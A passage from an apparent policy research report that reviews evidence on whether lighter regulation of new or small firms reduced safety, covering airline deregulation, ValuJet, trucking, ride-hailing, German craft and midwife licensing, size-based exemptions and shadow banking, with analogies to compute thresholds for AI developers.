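Together the three count as 1.96 fully fatal crashes in 1.67 million flights. Higgins calculated that if the new airlines had been as safe as the established ones, they would have had about a 1% chance of doing so badly. Luck therefore probably doesn't explain the whole difference, but the size of the difference is very uncertain. The new airlines would have been about 6 times as dangerous as the established ones, instead of 12, if they had had one fewer fully fatal crash. Most of them had no deaths. People Express made more than 520,000 flights without a death, though an airline with the group's average risk would have had slightly more than a 50% chance of doing the same.

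The whole market still became safer. The risk on all US domestic jets fell from 1 in 2.5 million flights in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86. Judging by the figures Rose quotes, the new airlines made about 5% of the flights and accounted for about 40% of the remaining risk. Barnett and Higgins concluded that the new airlines' extra risk cut recent progress by nearly half. That seems right if progress is measured as a ratio, since flying became about three times safer instead of almost five. The loss was smaller in terms of deaths. The risk per million flights fell from 0.40 to 0.14 and would have fallen to 0.08 without the new airlines, so they cancelled about a sixth of the improvement.

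New airlines look much better if researchers count all accidents, not just fatal ones. Rose found that virtually all such studies showed no significant disadvantage for new airlines. In one of them, published in 1989, Evans found that their accident rate was less than half that of established airlines, other things being equal. Evans thought the FAA might have been watching newly certified airlines more closely. Inexperience may help explain why new airlines did badly only on fatal accidents. In Rose's own data, airlines with more flying experience had fewer fatal accidents, but not clearly fewer accidents overall.

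The results also depend on which airlines count as new. Before 1978, World Airways had flown charters and Southwest had flown within Texas, but some researchers grouped them with companies that had never carried a passenger.

### Whether established airlines cut safety

If price competition had made established airlines careless, their accident rates should have risen. Oster and Zorn (1987), in *Deregulation's Impact On Airline Safety*, compared accident rates before and after the Act. The table shows the rates they found for the largest established airlines, known as trunk carriers, and for jet airlines that were new or had previously flown only charters or routes within one state.

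| Accidents per million departures | Trunk carriers, 1970–78 | Trunk carriers, 1979–85 | New and expanding jet airlines, 1979–85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Serious injury | 2.42 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Minor or no injury | 3.08 | 1.30 | 1.51 |

The trunk carriers improved on every measure in the table, although the fall in fatal accidents was not statistically significant. Smaller established airlines improved too. There is little sign that these airlines skimped on maintenance. Rose reported that accidents starting with an equipment failure fell by 71% between the two periods, more than accidents in general. A study of 42 jet engines found that airlines waited longer between overhauls after deregulation, but the engines were no more likely to shut down.

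Safety might still have improved faster without deregulation. Rose found that accident rates up to 1990 stayed close to the 1955–77 trend, rising slightly above it in the last four years. Using data up to 1996, Savage (1999) found in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States* that the accident rate for large airlines had been roughly flat since 1980 and was well above the 1960–78 trend. Savage thought the main reason was that the technology had stopped improving. Airlines were still flying Boeing 727s and DC-9s, and air traffic control had hardly changed. He thought it far-fetched to blame deregulation for that. Safety later improved again, at least worldwide. *Aviation Safety: A Whole New World?* found that the risk of death per boarding in 2008–17 was less than half that of the previous decade.

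The best evidence that financial pressure can reduce safety comes from *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990), a study of 35 large airlines between 1957 and 1986. Airlines with lower profits tended to have more accidents the following year. According to Rose's later review, a fall in operating margin from 10% to 5% of revenue was associated with about 5% more accidents and over 15% more fatal accidents. The link was strongest for small and medium-sized airlines and may not have existed for the largest. An entrant that undercut a weak competitor could therefore have made that competitor less safe, even if the same rules applied to both.

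There are two reasons to be careful with this result. Savage noted that about three-quarters of Rose's data came from before deregulation, when richer airlines may have bought safer jets sooner. Deregulation also may not have reduced profits, and Oster and Zorn thought it had probably helped airlines' finances.

Pilots were more worried than the accident records would suggest. Savage describes a 1986 survey by their union in which half said that deregulation had greatly affected safety. One in ten said their airline frequently pressed them to fly when required equipment was out of order, and another 40% said it sometimes did. The union had its own reasons to dislike deregulation, but pilots at loss-making airlines were more likely than others to report harm to safety, which fits Rose's findings. Savage suspected that airlines close to bankruptcy had been relying on earlier spending on training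 and aircraft, and that the industry had been lucky.

Passengers did little to punish unsafe airlines. Rose reviewed a study of 13 fatal accidents between 1978 and 1985, which estimated that the airlines lost 10% to 15% of one month's traffic, mostly within two months of the accident. After a DC-10 crashed at Sioux City in 1989, about a third of travellers avoided that type of aircraft for two weeks, but bookings were almost back to normal within eight weeks. Insurers charged an airline at fault in a crash extra liability premiums over the next five years, which added up to about 90% of one year's premium.

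Although these responses are weak, an airline has more reason to be careful than a company whose product mainly hurts outsiders, because a crash kills the airline's own customers and staff and destroys an expensive aircraft. Evidence that established airlines stayed safe under competition is therefore less reassuring about products that mainly hurt outsiders.

### Airlines in their first five years

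A second wave of new airlines appeared in the early 1990s. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, studied 79 airlines that were in their first five years at some point between 1990 and 1994. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1996) compared them with established airlines on accidents, less serious incidents such as engine malfunctions, and enforcement actions started by the FAA.

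| Rate per 100,000 departures | Accidents: new / established | Incidents: new / established | Enforcement actions: new / established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large airlines | 1.35 / 0.30 | 11.5 / 5.1 | 64.3 / 7.8 |
| Commuter airlines | 0.48 / 0.46 | 7.6 / 5.8 | 7.0 / 6.2 |
| All airlines | 0.60 / 0.36 | 8.1 / 5.4 | 14.8 / 7.3 |

The overall accident rate was about two-thirds higher for new airlines than for established ones, but part of this gap comes from the mix of airlines. Among established airlines, commuter airlines had a higher accident rate than large ones, and commuter airlines made 86% of new airlines' departures but only a third of established airlines'. Flight Safety Foundation's *Report Says Lapses in Oversight of New Airlines Illustrate "Long-standing Problems"* (1997) reprinted the full counts, which allow a correction for this. If new airlines had matched the established rate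 within each category, they would have had 9.5 accidents, but they had 13. Chance alone would produce an excess at least that large about one time in six.

Almost all of the excess came from new large airlines, which had four accidents when about one would have been expected at the established airlines' rate. New commuter airlines were practically as safe as established ones by this measure.

The data on incidents and enforcement are more plentiful, but they depend on what airlines report and what inspectors notice. The FAA inspected new large airlines about three times as often per departure as established ones, so it had more chances to find violations. This explains only part of their higher enforcement rate, because they still faced about two and a half times as many enforcement actions per inspection. The problems were concentrated in a few companies. More than half of all new airlines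 had no incidents, and GAO cautioned that its figures didn't show that new airlines were unsafe.

Savage made a similar comparison for 1991–95 and found that new jet airlines had 50% more accidents and incidents per departure than established ones. But the new airlines' pilots deviated from instructions and rules less often.

The incident rate for new commuter airlines rose from 5.6 per 100,000 departures in their first year to 11.6 in their third, then fell to 4.8 in their fifth. New large airlines also had a low rate in their first year, though their rates for later years are based on very few flights. FAA officials suggested that fleets had grown faster than the airlines could train staff and maintain aircraft. If so, the danger comes from rapid growth as well as inexperience, and a regulator that watches a company closely only in its first year will miss the worst period.

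### ValuJet and the inspection reforms

ValuJet, a low-fare airline based in Atlanta, grew unusually fast, from two aircraft when it began flying in October 1993 to 47 about two years later. In October 1994, FAA inspectors found 35 violations, according to GAO. ValuJet had flown one aircraft with broken cargo door locks and made more than 140 flights with a leaking hydraulic line. The fine for those two violations was $8,500. Inspectors found another 58 violations in September 1995.

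In January and February 1996, ValuJet aircraft ran off runways three times, a landing gear collapsed, and a tail struck the ground on landing, FlightGlobal reported. The FAA then began a special review of the airline. *In Wake of ValuJet Crash, More Turbulence* (Government Executive, 1996) reports that by 2 May the FAA had singled out ValuJet's accident record among low-cost airlines in an internal analysis. On 11 May, ValuJet Flight 592 caught fire and crashed near Miami, killing all 110 people on board. Three days after the crash, FAA head David Hinson told a Senate committee that low-cost airlines were no less safe than the major ones. In June, ValuJet agreed to stop flying. It resumed flights at the end of September with a much smaller fleet.

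ValuJet had to follow the same rules as its older rivals, so weak enforcement was a larger factor than lighter rules for entrants. Through 1994, ValuJet's incident rate was 40% above the average for new large airlines, but the FAA had inspected it only about a third as often as the others. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, traced the fire to oxygen generators that a maintenance contractor had packed unsafely. It blamed the contractor, ValuJet for supervising the contractor poorly, and the FAA for not requiring smoke detectors or fire suppression in that type of cargo hold. The lack of such a requirement also endangered passengers on established airlines.

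Deregulation left the airline safety rules unchanged but made them harder to enforce because the FAA's inspectors were overstretched. Savage cites an estimate that the number of inspectors per airline fell from 4 in 1978 to 1.5 in 1985, as the number of large jet airlines rose from 60 to 148. The FAA admitted that it had mostly neglected routine inspections during those years because it was busy certifying new airlines.

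After the ValuJet crash, the FAA spent 90 days reviewing its own methods. The review recommended closer surveillance of every new airline for at least its first five years. FlightGlobal reported that the FAA also planned to limit how fast new airlines could grow and how much maintenance they could contract out. In 1997, the FAA set up a national team to help local offices review new airlines during certification and the first year of flying. A new inspection system followed in October 1998. It replaced random checks with a systematic examination of each part of an airline, from maintenance to crew training, according to AviationPros' *Low Fare Airlines 10 Years After ValuJet Flight 592*.

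GAO had also asked for measures of each airline's safety that passengers could use. The FAA put some data online, but GAO judged this insufficient because there was still no agreed measure for comparing airlines. The reforms therefore did more to strengthen enforcement than to help passengers recognise a careful airline.

### Commuter airlines under lighter rules

Commuter airlines are a closer test of lighter rules than the new jet airlines, because the FAA required less of them than of large airlines. They flew small, mostly propeller-driven aircraft on short routes. After 1978, large airlines could abandon unprofitable routes to small towns, and commuter airlines took over many of these routes, so their passengers moved to more lightly regulated airlines.

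According to Oster and Zorn, commuter airlines had 2.65 passenger deaths per million boardings in 1970–78, about seven times the rate of the trunk carriers. In 1978 the FAA tightened its rules for commuter airlines on pilot qualifications, crew training, maintenance and safety equipment. The death rate fell by more than half, to 1.27, in 1979–85. Rose noted that most of the improvement was in accidents caused by equipment failure, pilot error and weather, the kinds the new rules would be expected to prevent.

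The aircraft changed at the same time as the rules. Savage attributed most of the improvement to bigger planes with turboprop engines. The share of the commuter fleet with piston engines fell from 74% in 1978 to 26% in 1994. His explanation is compatible with Rose's, and nobody has convincingly separated the effects of the rules and the aircraft. How a company ran its operations also seems to have mattered. Rose pointed out that commuters flying as part of the system run by Allegheny, a large airline, matched the jets' safety record in 1970–80, and that differences in routes and equipment were unlikely to be the whole reason.

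Passengers who switched from jets to commuter airlines faced less extra danger than the industry averages suggest. The commuter airlines that replaced jets were mostly large ones, which were safer than the small ones, and they made fewer stops on the way. Rose reports Oster and Zorn's figures for these routes as 0.87 deaths per million trips by commuter airline and 0.60 by jet. Driving the same route carried a risk of about 2 deaths per million trips, and more frequent flights led some people to fly instead of drive.

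The established jet airlines left the routes, and their accident rates elsewhere kept falling. Passengers on those routes were less safe because they had moved to commuter airlines, which were more dangerous, not because the jet airlines had lowered their own safety to compete.

From 1978, the lighter rules applied to aircraft with up to 30 seats. In December 1995 the FAA decided that aircraft with 10 or more seats would come under the rules for large airlines from 1997. Savage estimated that the stricter rules would then cover more than 98% of commuter flying. Much of the industry was already under them, because airlines had bought larger aircraft or had chosen to follow the stricter rules. Savage also estimated that flying under the lighter rules in 1992–96 was only about 20% riskier per trip, after allowing for the number of stops. The reform therefore had less risk to remove than the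 1978 reform. Its effect is also hard to evaluate, because few scheduled flights remained under the lighter rules afterwards.

Small operators that fly passengers on demand, called air taxis, stayed under lighter rules. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1992) found that their accident rate in 1990 and early 1991 was about 13 times that of large airlines and 5 times that of commuter airlines. More than a quarter of air taxis had missed a required inspection in 1990. Light rules and weak enforcement may have contributed to the higher accident rate, but so may the aircraft and airports that air taxis use.

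Savage estimated that deregulation caused roughly 9 to 12 extra airline deaths a year: 5 to 8 from the switch from jets to commuter airlines, 2.5 from airlines in financial trouble and 1.3 from new jet airlines. He also estimated that cheaper and more frequent flights prevented 200 to 300 road deaths a year because people flew instead of driving. On these figures, opening the market saved lives overall, even though the new airlines were more dangerous than the old ones, because flying replaced something much riskier. That won't be true of every new product.

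### Trucking and the monitoring of new carriers

The Motor Carrier Act of 1980 opened interstate trucking to new entrants, much as the 1978 Act had done for airlines. The number of licensed carriers more than doubled within a decade, and most newcomers were small. But Congress made safety regulation stricter at about the same time. In 1982 it authorised grants for states to inspect trucks at the roadside, and in 1986 it ordered national standards for commercial driving licences.

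Fatal crashes involving large trucks roughly halved per mile travelled between 1980 and the late 1990s. Cars also became safer over those years, so the fall doesn't show that either deregulation or the stricter rules helped. It does make it unlikely that established carriers as a whole became much more dangerous. But Thomas Corsi and Philip Fanara found in 1989 that new carriers had higher accident rates than established ones.

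Competition may still have reduced safety somewhat by lowering drivers' pay. The economist Michael Belzer argued that deregulation pushed wages down and led drivers to work longer hours to make up the lost income. He and his colleagues later studied a large established carrier, J.B. Hunt, and found that better-paid drivers had fewer crashes. Price competition could plausibly make an incumbent less careful in this way without any exemption, though a firm that pays more may also attract better drivers.

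In 1999, Congress responded to concerns about new carriers by requiring extra scrutiny of them. The resulting programme began in 2003. It lets a new interstate carrier start work after registering, but the government monitors the carrier for 18 months and audits its safety management. Since the end of 2009, a carrier has automatically failed the audit if it violated any of 16 basic requirements, for instance by having no drug and alcohol testing programme. A carrier that doesn't fix the problem loses its registration. A 2012 law required audits within 12 months for freight carriers and 120 days for bus companies.

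The programme supervises carriers more closely because they are new, whatever their size, and a probation period for new AI developers could work similarly. The programme's effect on crashes is hard to measure. Carriers that survive 18 months would probably have fewer crashes than beginners even without an audit, because they have gained experience and some of the worst carriers have gone out of business. A convincing test would compare carriers audited early with similar carriers audited late.

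### Ride-hailing and road deaths

Uber and Lyft began letting people carry passengers in their own cars in about 2012. California created a separate legal category for such companies in 2013, and many other places followed. The companies had to check drivers' records and provide insurance, but their drivers usually didn't need a taxi licence. Entry was opened, and the new companies and drivers also had different and often lighter duties than taxis.

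Researchers disagree about what happened to road deaths:

- Noli Brazil and David Kirk (2016) looked at the 100 largest American metropolitan areas and found no link between Uber's arrival and traffic deaths.
- Brad Greenwood and Sunil Wattal (2017) found that Uber's cheaper service reduced alcohol-related road deaths in California by about 4% to 6%.
- John Barrios, Yael Hochberg and Hanyi Yi (2020) found that ride-hailing increased fatal accidents in American cities by about 3%, partly because it put more cars on the road.
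- Michael Anderson and Lucas Davis (2021) found that Uber reduced alcohol-related deaths by about 6% and all traffic deaths by about 4%.

The studies' results probably differ partly because the researchers measured ride-hailing in different ways. Most used the date a service started in a city, although few people may have ridden with it in the first months. Anderson and Davis used Uber's ride counts, which are a better measure, but they depended on the company for the data. Both effects could also be real, since ride-hailing can keep drunk people from driving while adding traffic from drivers looking for their next passenger.

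All four studies counted the road deaths in an area, whoever was driving, so they can't show whether ride-hailing drivers are more dangerous than taxi drivers, or whether taxi drivers became less careful. Scott Wallsten (2015) found that complaints per taxi trip in New York fell as Uber grew, which suggests that competition improved the service. But passengers notice a rude driver or a broken card reader much more easily than worn brakes, so fewer complaints don't necessarily mean that taxis became safer.

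Toronto is one of the few places where lighter rules for newcomers clearly led lawmakers to lower the standard for everyone, the last step in the causal chain. When the city legalised Uber in 2016, it stopped requiring taxi drivers to take its training course, so that both kinds of driver would compete on similar terms. In 2018, a passenger died in a crash while riding with an inexperienced Uber driver. The following year, the council voted to require training for both taxi and ride-hailing drivers.

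## Studies of relaxed licensing and small-firm exemptions

Some laws lift a duty from certain firms and leave it on similar ones. Economists call this a natural experiment, because the firms still under the duty show roughly what would have happened to the others without the change. They usually estimate the law's effect by subtracting the change among firms still under the duty from the change among exempted firms, a method called difference-in-differences. *Regulatory Effects of the Amendment to the HwO in 2004* (Rostam-Afschar, 2015) reports that in the German trades that lost a licensing requirement in 2004, the self-employed share of workers rose by 2.2 percentage points between 2003 and 2008. Among all German workers it rose by 0.4 points, so the reform may explain about 1.8 points of the increase.

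### Germany drops the master craftsman rule

Before 2004, anyone opening a craft business in Germany generally needed a master craftsman certificate (*Meisterbrief*). The certificate takes about two years of coursework, and the examination costs €2,000 to €10,000. In January 2004 the government dropped the requirement for 53 of 94 trades, by Rostam-Afschar's count. *Entry Barriers and the Labor Market Outcomes of Incumbent Workers* (Lergetporer, Ruhose and Simon, 2018) counts 52 of 93. Tilers and weavers no longer needed the certificate, while plumbers, electricians and hairdressers still did. In most of the trades that kept the requirement, experienced journeymen got an easier route to opening a business.

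The reform provides limited evidence about safety because of the trades it covered. The government kept the requirement in 31 trades because bad work there could endanger people, and in others because they trained many apprentices. It therefore dropped the requirement mostly in trades where a mistake costs the customer money but seldom injures anyone.

The table combines results from Lergetporer and colleagues, who followed workers through social security records, with figures from a review by Bizer, Haverkamp and Proeger (2019). The review, *Stellungnahme zur Wiedereinführung der Meisterpflicht im Handwerk*, argued for bringing the requirement back.

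| Outcome in the deregulated trades | Result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Number of businesses | Doubled by 2006, more than tripled by 2014 | Little change in trades that kept the rule |
| Master examinations | Fell by 60% | A slight fall in trades that kept the rule |
| Start-ups that survived five years | 69% of those founded in 2001, 46% of those founded in 2007 | No comparison group |
| Owners with a master certificate in 2017 | 74% of those who started before the reform, 26% of those who started after it | No comparison group |
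| Daily earnings of workers already in the trade | 2.3% lower on average in 2004–14 | Similar workers in trades that kept the rule |
| Unemployment among those workers | 0.7 percentage points higher | Similar workers in trades that kept the rule |

The survival figures probably overstate the reform's effect, because businesses founded in 2007 had to get through the recession of 2009. Rostam-Afschar's survey data showed no clear change in closures. But *Entry Barriers and Business Dynamism* (Bredtmann, Otten and Rammert, 2025), which used administrative records covering every firm, found that closures rose some time after openings did.

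The new firms reduced incomes at existing firms surprisingly little. Lergetporer and colleagues compared the result with a reform in Mexico that increased the number of firms by only 5% and reduced the income of existing businesses by about 3%. In Germany the number of firms tripled, yet workers at existing firms lost a similar share of theirs. Most of the new businesses consisted of one person, and customers apparently didn't regard them as a full substitute for a master's firm. An exemption can therefore attract many entrants without drawing many customers away from existing firms, which is a reason not to infer link 4 of the argument about lighter rules from a count of new firms. Investment by established firms didn't change noticeably, though nobody measured whether they took less care over their work.

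Training did decline, but later than critics expected. Rostam-Afschar found only a slight fall in apprenticeships in data that ended a few years after the reform. Runst and Thomä (2018), in *Does occupational deregulation affect in-company vocational training?*, found a clear negative effect over a longer period. A master certificate entitles its holder to train apprentices, while other business owners normally have to pass a separate trainer's examination. The decline was delayed because the government suspended this examination from 2003 to 2009. Once it returned, owners without a master certificate had to pay extra to take on an apprentice, and fewer did. If skilled workers make fewer mistakes, some of the harm from the reform would appear only after a decade or more.

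There is little evidence on how the reform affected the quality of work. Bizer and colleagues found no study that isolated this effect, and the price data were too poor to show whether customers paid less. *Masterful Meisters?* (Fredriksen, Runst and Bizer, 2019) found that firms run by masters received better reviews on an online marketplace and stayed on it longer. But after 2004 the master certificate was voluntary in these trades, so the people who earned it may already have been more committed craftsmen. In a survey, expert assessors said that tilers without formal qualifications caused more damage, but the tilers' trade association commissioned the survey, and its members stood to gain from that answer.

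### Germany brings part of the rule back

In 2020 the government restored the requirement for twelve of the trades, including tiling and organ building. The minister responsible argued that this would improve quality. A commentary from DIW Berlin, an economic research institute, called the 2004 reform a success and the reversal a return to privileges that the craft lobby had sought since the nineteenth century. The law calls for an evaluation that covers the protection of life and health, according to *Evaluierung 4.Gesetz zur Änderung der HwO (4. HwO-Novelle)* (2025), an entry in the Bundestag's Lobbyregister filed by an association of wood turners and toymakers.

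So far, the effects look like the reverse of those in 2004. Bredtmann and colleagues compared the twelve trades with those that stayed deregulated. Master examinations rose, while openings, closures and the number of firms fell. Runst and Thomä reached a similar conclusion in *Deregulierung, Re-Regulierung* (2024) but cautioned that it might not hold up in longer studies. The rule also returned just before the first Covid lockdown, as Haverkamp, Runst and Proeger pointed out in *Das Handwerk zwischen Corona-Krise und Rückvermeisterung* (2021), so early estimates may include some effects of the pandemic.

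Existing businesses could carry on without the certificate, so firms that had entered under the lighter rule kept its advantage and only later entrants faced the stricter one. New firms may also be able to avoid the stricter rule. Bizer and colleagues noted that some trades, such as painting and interior decorating, overlap so much that a founder can register in whichever has the lighter requirements. They warned that a licence for one trade could have no effect unless it also covered overlapping trades.

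### Midwives, dentists and electricians

The best evidence that licensing can save lives comes from midwifery. In *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020) studied the United States between 1900 and 1940, when 22 states and at least a dozen cities and towns began to require midwives to be licensed. They compared changes in maternal deaths between places that introduced a requirement and places that hadn't, and found that licensing reduced deaths by 7% to 8%. About 700 mothers died per 100,000 live births early in this period, so the reduction is roughly 50 deaths per 100,000 births.

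States with midwife licensing might also have been learning about hygiene faster than other states. To check this, Anderson and colleagues looked at deaths from tetanus and from sepsis unrelated to childbirth, which better hygiene should also have reduced. Licensing had no apparent effect on either. Another strength is that most women gave birth at home with a single attendant, so deaths were easier to link to the attendant's skill than they would be in a modern hospital.

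The 7% to 8% fall in deaths is an average over all mothers, including those attended by doctors. If midwives attended half of births, both groups of mothers faced equal risks, and only the midwives' patients benefited, then deaths among those patients would have fallen by about 15%. Some of the improvement could also have come from women switching attendants.

Doctors, who competed with midwives for patients, had campaigned hard for these laws. They blamed midwives for childbed fever, although several studies at the time found that mothers attended by doctors were more likely to die than those attended by trained midwives. The laws fit the usual story of incumbents using regulation against their rivals, yet they still appear to have saved lives, so evidence that an industry wanted a rule doesn't settle whether the rule protects the public.

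Evidence from other countries is mixed. *Midwives and Maternal Mortality* (Pettersson-Lidbom, 2015) estimated that doubling the number of trained midwives in nineteenth-century Sweden reduced maternal deaths by 20% to 40%. However, Swedish law still allowed untrained women to attend births where no trained midwife was available, so the benefit may have come from training more midwives rather than from excluding untrained women. In England, trained midwives attended a growing share of births after the Midwives Act of 1902, but *Mrs Killer and Dr Crook* (Reid, 2012) noted that national figures for stillbirths and deaths of mothers and newborns didn't improve as expected. The English evidence is weaker than that from the American states because a national trend has no comparison group.

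Studies of other occupations have found much less benefit. In *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?* (2000), Morris Kleiner and Robert Kudrle examined the dental records of 464 new Air Force recruits from states with stricter and looser dental licensing. Recruits from the strict states didn't have healthier teeth, but dental work there cost about 11% more. The sample was small, and the higher prices may have hidden some benefit of strict licensing by keeping people away from good dentists.

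*Consumer Protection in an Online World* (2020), by Chiara Farronato, Andrey Fradkin, Bradley Larsen and Erik Brynjolfsson, uses data on around a million requests for work on an American website for home repairs and improvements. Customers chose by price and reviews, and paid little attention to whether the site had verified a worker's licence. In a separate survey of more than 5,000 people who had recently hired someone for home improvements, about 1% gave licensing as one of their main reasons for choosing that person. Where states licensed an occupation more strictly, fewer workers competed for each job and prices were higher, but customers weren't more satisfied or more likely to use the site again.

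The comparisons differ in their starting points, since most American midwives had worked under no rules, while every state already licensed dentists. Moving from no rules to a basic standard may bring most of the benefit, particularly when practitioners learn a simple precaution that works. North Carolina required midwives to wash their hands long before it licensed them. Anderson and colleagues gave the same reason for caution in applying modern studies of small licensing changes to markets without licensing.

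The effect of licensing also depends on whether customers can judge the work. A homeowner can see crooked tiles and write a bad review, so reviews can partly replace a licence, but a woman in labour in 1910 could hardly tell whether her midwife would give her an infection. Review scores are also a poor measure of hidden dangers, since a customer may give five stars to an electrician whose wiring starts a fire three years later. The home-services study therefore suggests that licensing adds little to the quality customers notice, but it does not show whether licensing improves safety.

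Licensing can also cause deaths if it makes a service too expensive for some customers. Sidney Carroll and Robert Gaston found in 1981 that American states with the strictest licensing of electricians had fewer electricians and more accidental electrocutions, perhaps because more people did their own wiring. States differ in many ways, so the link may not be causal. But the finding does show that the risk of severe harm isn't enough reason to expect licensing to help. The effect on safety also depends on what customers do instead, as it did when cheap flights drew people away from the roads.

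By these criteria, advanced AI is closer to midwifery in 1900 than to tiling. Its worst harms are severe, customers can't easily judge the danger, and developers in most places start with few duties. The analogy is weakest on precautions, because hand-washing was known to prevent infection, whereas developers have much less evidence that any particular test prevents a disaster.

### Firms that stay below the threshold

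Unlike licensing, size exemptions give firms an incentive to stay small. After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required listed American companies to assess their internal controls (their checks against error and fraud) and to have an outside auditor examine the assessment. Regulators let companies postpone compliance if outside investors held less than $75 million of their shares.

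Feng Gao, Joanna Shuang Wu and Jerold Zimmerman compared such companies with control firms in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (2009). The companies under the threshold invested less, paid more cash to shareholders, reduced the number of shares held by outsiders and released more bad news, all of which helped keep the value of those shares down. Bruce (2022), in *An Economic Analysis of Business Exemptions from Public Policies*, noted that these were legitimate business activities. A regulator therefore couldn't have stopped them by policing fraud.

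Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay's *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption* (2017) estimates both what companies saved by being exempt from the outside audit and what the exemption cost, which hardly any study of exemptions has done. It estimates that exempt companies saved about $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. Some of these companies, however, reported sound controls when they probably had weak ones. The paper estimates that leaving those weaknesses unfixed cost about $719 million in lost earnings, and that share prices were slow to reflect $935 million of bad news. These figures depend on a statistical guess about which companies had hidden problems. They still suggest that an exemption can cost more than it saves, even when most of the harm falls on the exempt firms' own shareholders, who have a strong reason to prevent it.

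In France, many labour laws start to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees. It must then set up a works council and a health and safety committee, and follow a more expensive procedure for large layoffs. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen studied the effects of these rules in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), using data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007. In 2000, 416 manufacturing firms had exactly 49 employees and only 160 had 50. They estimated that the rules had the same effect as a 2.3% tax on labour and cost the French economy 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could have fallen freely. Small firms gained, while workers and large firms lost.

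Some of the clustering may come from firms with slightly more than 50 employees reporting fewer. Nila Ceci-Renaud and Paul-Antoine Chevalier, who studied the same threshold in 2010, found much less clustering in payroll declarations than in the tax data. A firm that really stays at 49 employees gives up output and may therefore do less total harm, as Kaplow showed in theory. A firm that misreports avoids the safety committee without reducing its output. The loss of GDP would also be smaller if fewer firms had actually limited their size.

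An AI developer could stay below a threshold of 10^26 FLOP by stopping a training run early or by choosing a convenient method of counting compute. None of the French or American studies shows whether firms just below a threshold injured more workers or cheated more customers than they would have above it. Bruce found little or no evidence on whether particular exemptions had led to good outcomes. Exemptions can cover a large part of the economy. By his figures, 94% of American workplaces had fewer than 50 employees in 2019, and together they employed 39% of workers.

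### What compliance costs firms of different sizes

The case for exemptions rests on the claim that rules cost small firms more relative to their size. Douglas and Land Pejoska surveyed the research for the Australian Treasury in *Regulation and small business* and found that this is true when every firm faces the same requirements. In practice, requirements often differ between firms.

Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, measured how much firms spend on complying with regulation. They rated 19,636 job tasks by how closely each was related to regulation, then combined the ratings with data on jobs and wages at about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014. By their most cautious measure, the average firm spent 1.34% of its wage bill on compliance.

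Firms with around 500 employees spent the largest share of their wage bill on compliance, a share about 47% larger than that of the smallest firms and 18% larger than that of the largest. Trebbi and colleagues attributed the rise up to that size partly to tiered regulation, and found no evidence that regulators enforced the rules differently for small and large firms. The fall above 500 employees is consistent with fixed compliance costs, since large firms leave more of the work to specialists.

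Small firms have a similar advantage under environmental rules. Randy Becker, Carl Pasurka and Ronald Shadbegian analyzed a government survey of American factories in *Do Environmental Regulations Disproportionately Affect Small Businesses?* (2013) and found that smaller factories spent less on pollution control per dollar of output, even after allowing for differences such as industry, state and age. The spending figures can't show whether the smaller factories were cleaner, had fewer duties or just complied less.

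These results weaken the claim that American regulation as a whole burdens the smallest firms most, but they don't refute the argument about fixed costs. Small firms may spend little on compliance because exemptions work as intended. Trebbi and colleagues also left out two costs that an entrant is likely to face, the initial cost of learning the rules and payments to outside lawyers and consultants, as well as firms that never opened because compliance would have been too expensive. Their figures do suggest that the heaviest burden may fall on a firm that is outgrowing its exemptions but isn't yet large enough to have a compliance department. A sudden jump in duties at a threshold would make that stage harder.

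### Counting rare harms

The natural experiments best support the early steps of the argument: safety requirements and licences burden firms, firms go out of their way to avoid them, and removing a licence brings in entrants. The German results only weakly support the claim that these entrants take many customers. None of the studies measured whether firms still bound by the rules became less careful when exempt rivals arrived. The argument ends with lawmakers lowering the general standard, but German lawmakers restored the licence in twelve trades.

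The midwife study is unusual in measuring deaths, which it could do because deaths in childbirth were common. A simple comparison needs about 380,000 births in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 7.5% fall from 700 deaths per 100,000 births. The United States had well over 2 million births a year, so there was enough data. If deaths had been a hundred times rarer, each group would have needed about 38 million births.

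No such comparison is possible for catastrophes that a handful of AI developers might cause. Ten years without a disaster among exempt developers would be only weak evidence that they posed little risk. Researchers would have to count warning signs instead, as the GAO did with engine malfunctions and other incidents at new airlines. They could use the incident reports required by the three American state laws to compare large and smaller frontier developers. But developers below the 10^26 FLOP threshold don't have to file those reports, so the most lightly regulated entrants would be missing from the data.

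## Lightly regulated lenders and the behaviour of banks

The licensing studies gave their weakest evidence on whether customers move to firms under lighter rules and whether the firms still under strict rules then become less careful. Research on banking covers both steps. It provides good evidence that customers move, but economists still disagree about whether competition makes banks take more risk.

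### Mortgages move to non-bank lenders

Non-bank lenders, often called shadow banks, make loans without taking deposits, so most banking rules don't apply to them. *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2017) found that shadow banks' share of new American mortgages grew from about 30% in 2007 to 50% in 2015. Their share grew from about 45% to 75% among loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, which helps people with low incomes or poor credit to buy homes.

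In the German trades, the government had removed a duty from some firms, whereas in mortgage lending the gap in regulation widened because rules for banks became stricter after the 2008 financial crisis. Technology also improved over the same years, and online lenders such as Quicken Loans began approving mortgages without a loan officer. To separate the effects of regulation and technology on non-banks' market share, Buchak and colleagues compared counties. Online lending was spreading across the whole country, but banks in some counties faced heavier new regulatory burdens than banks in others. The table shows how much more market share non-banks gained where the burden was greater by one standard deviation, a typical difference between counties.

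| New burden on banks | Measure for each county | Extra gain in non-banks' share |
|---|---|---|
| Higher capital requirements | Rise in local banks' capital ratios, 2008–15 | 3.4 points |
| Lawsuits over mortgages | Settlements by the banks that lent there | 2.0 points |
| Stricter treatment of the right to collect mortgage payments for a fee | Local banks' reliance on these rights as capital in 2008 | 1.9 points |
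| Closure of a lenient regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision | Share of 2008 loans from lenders it supervised | 1.2 points |

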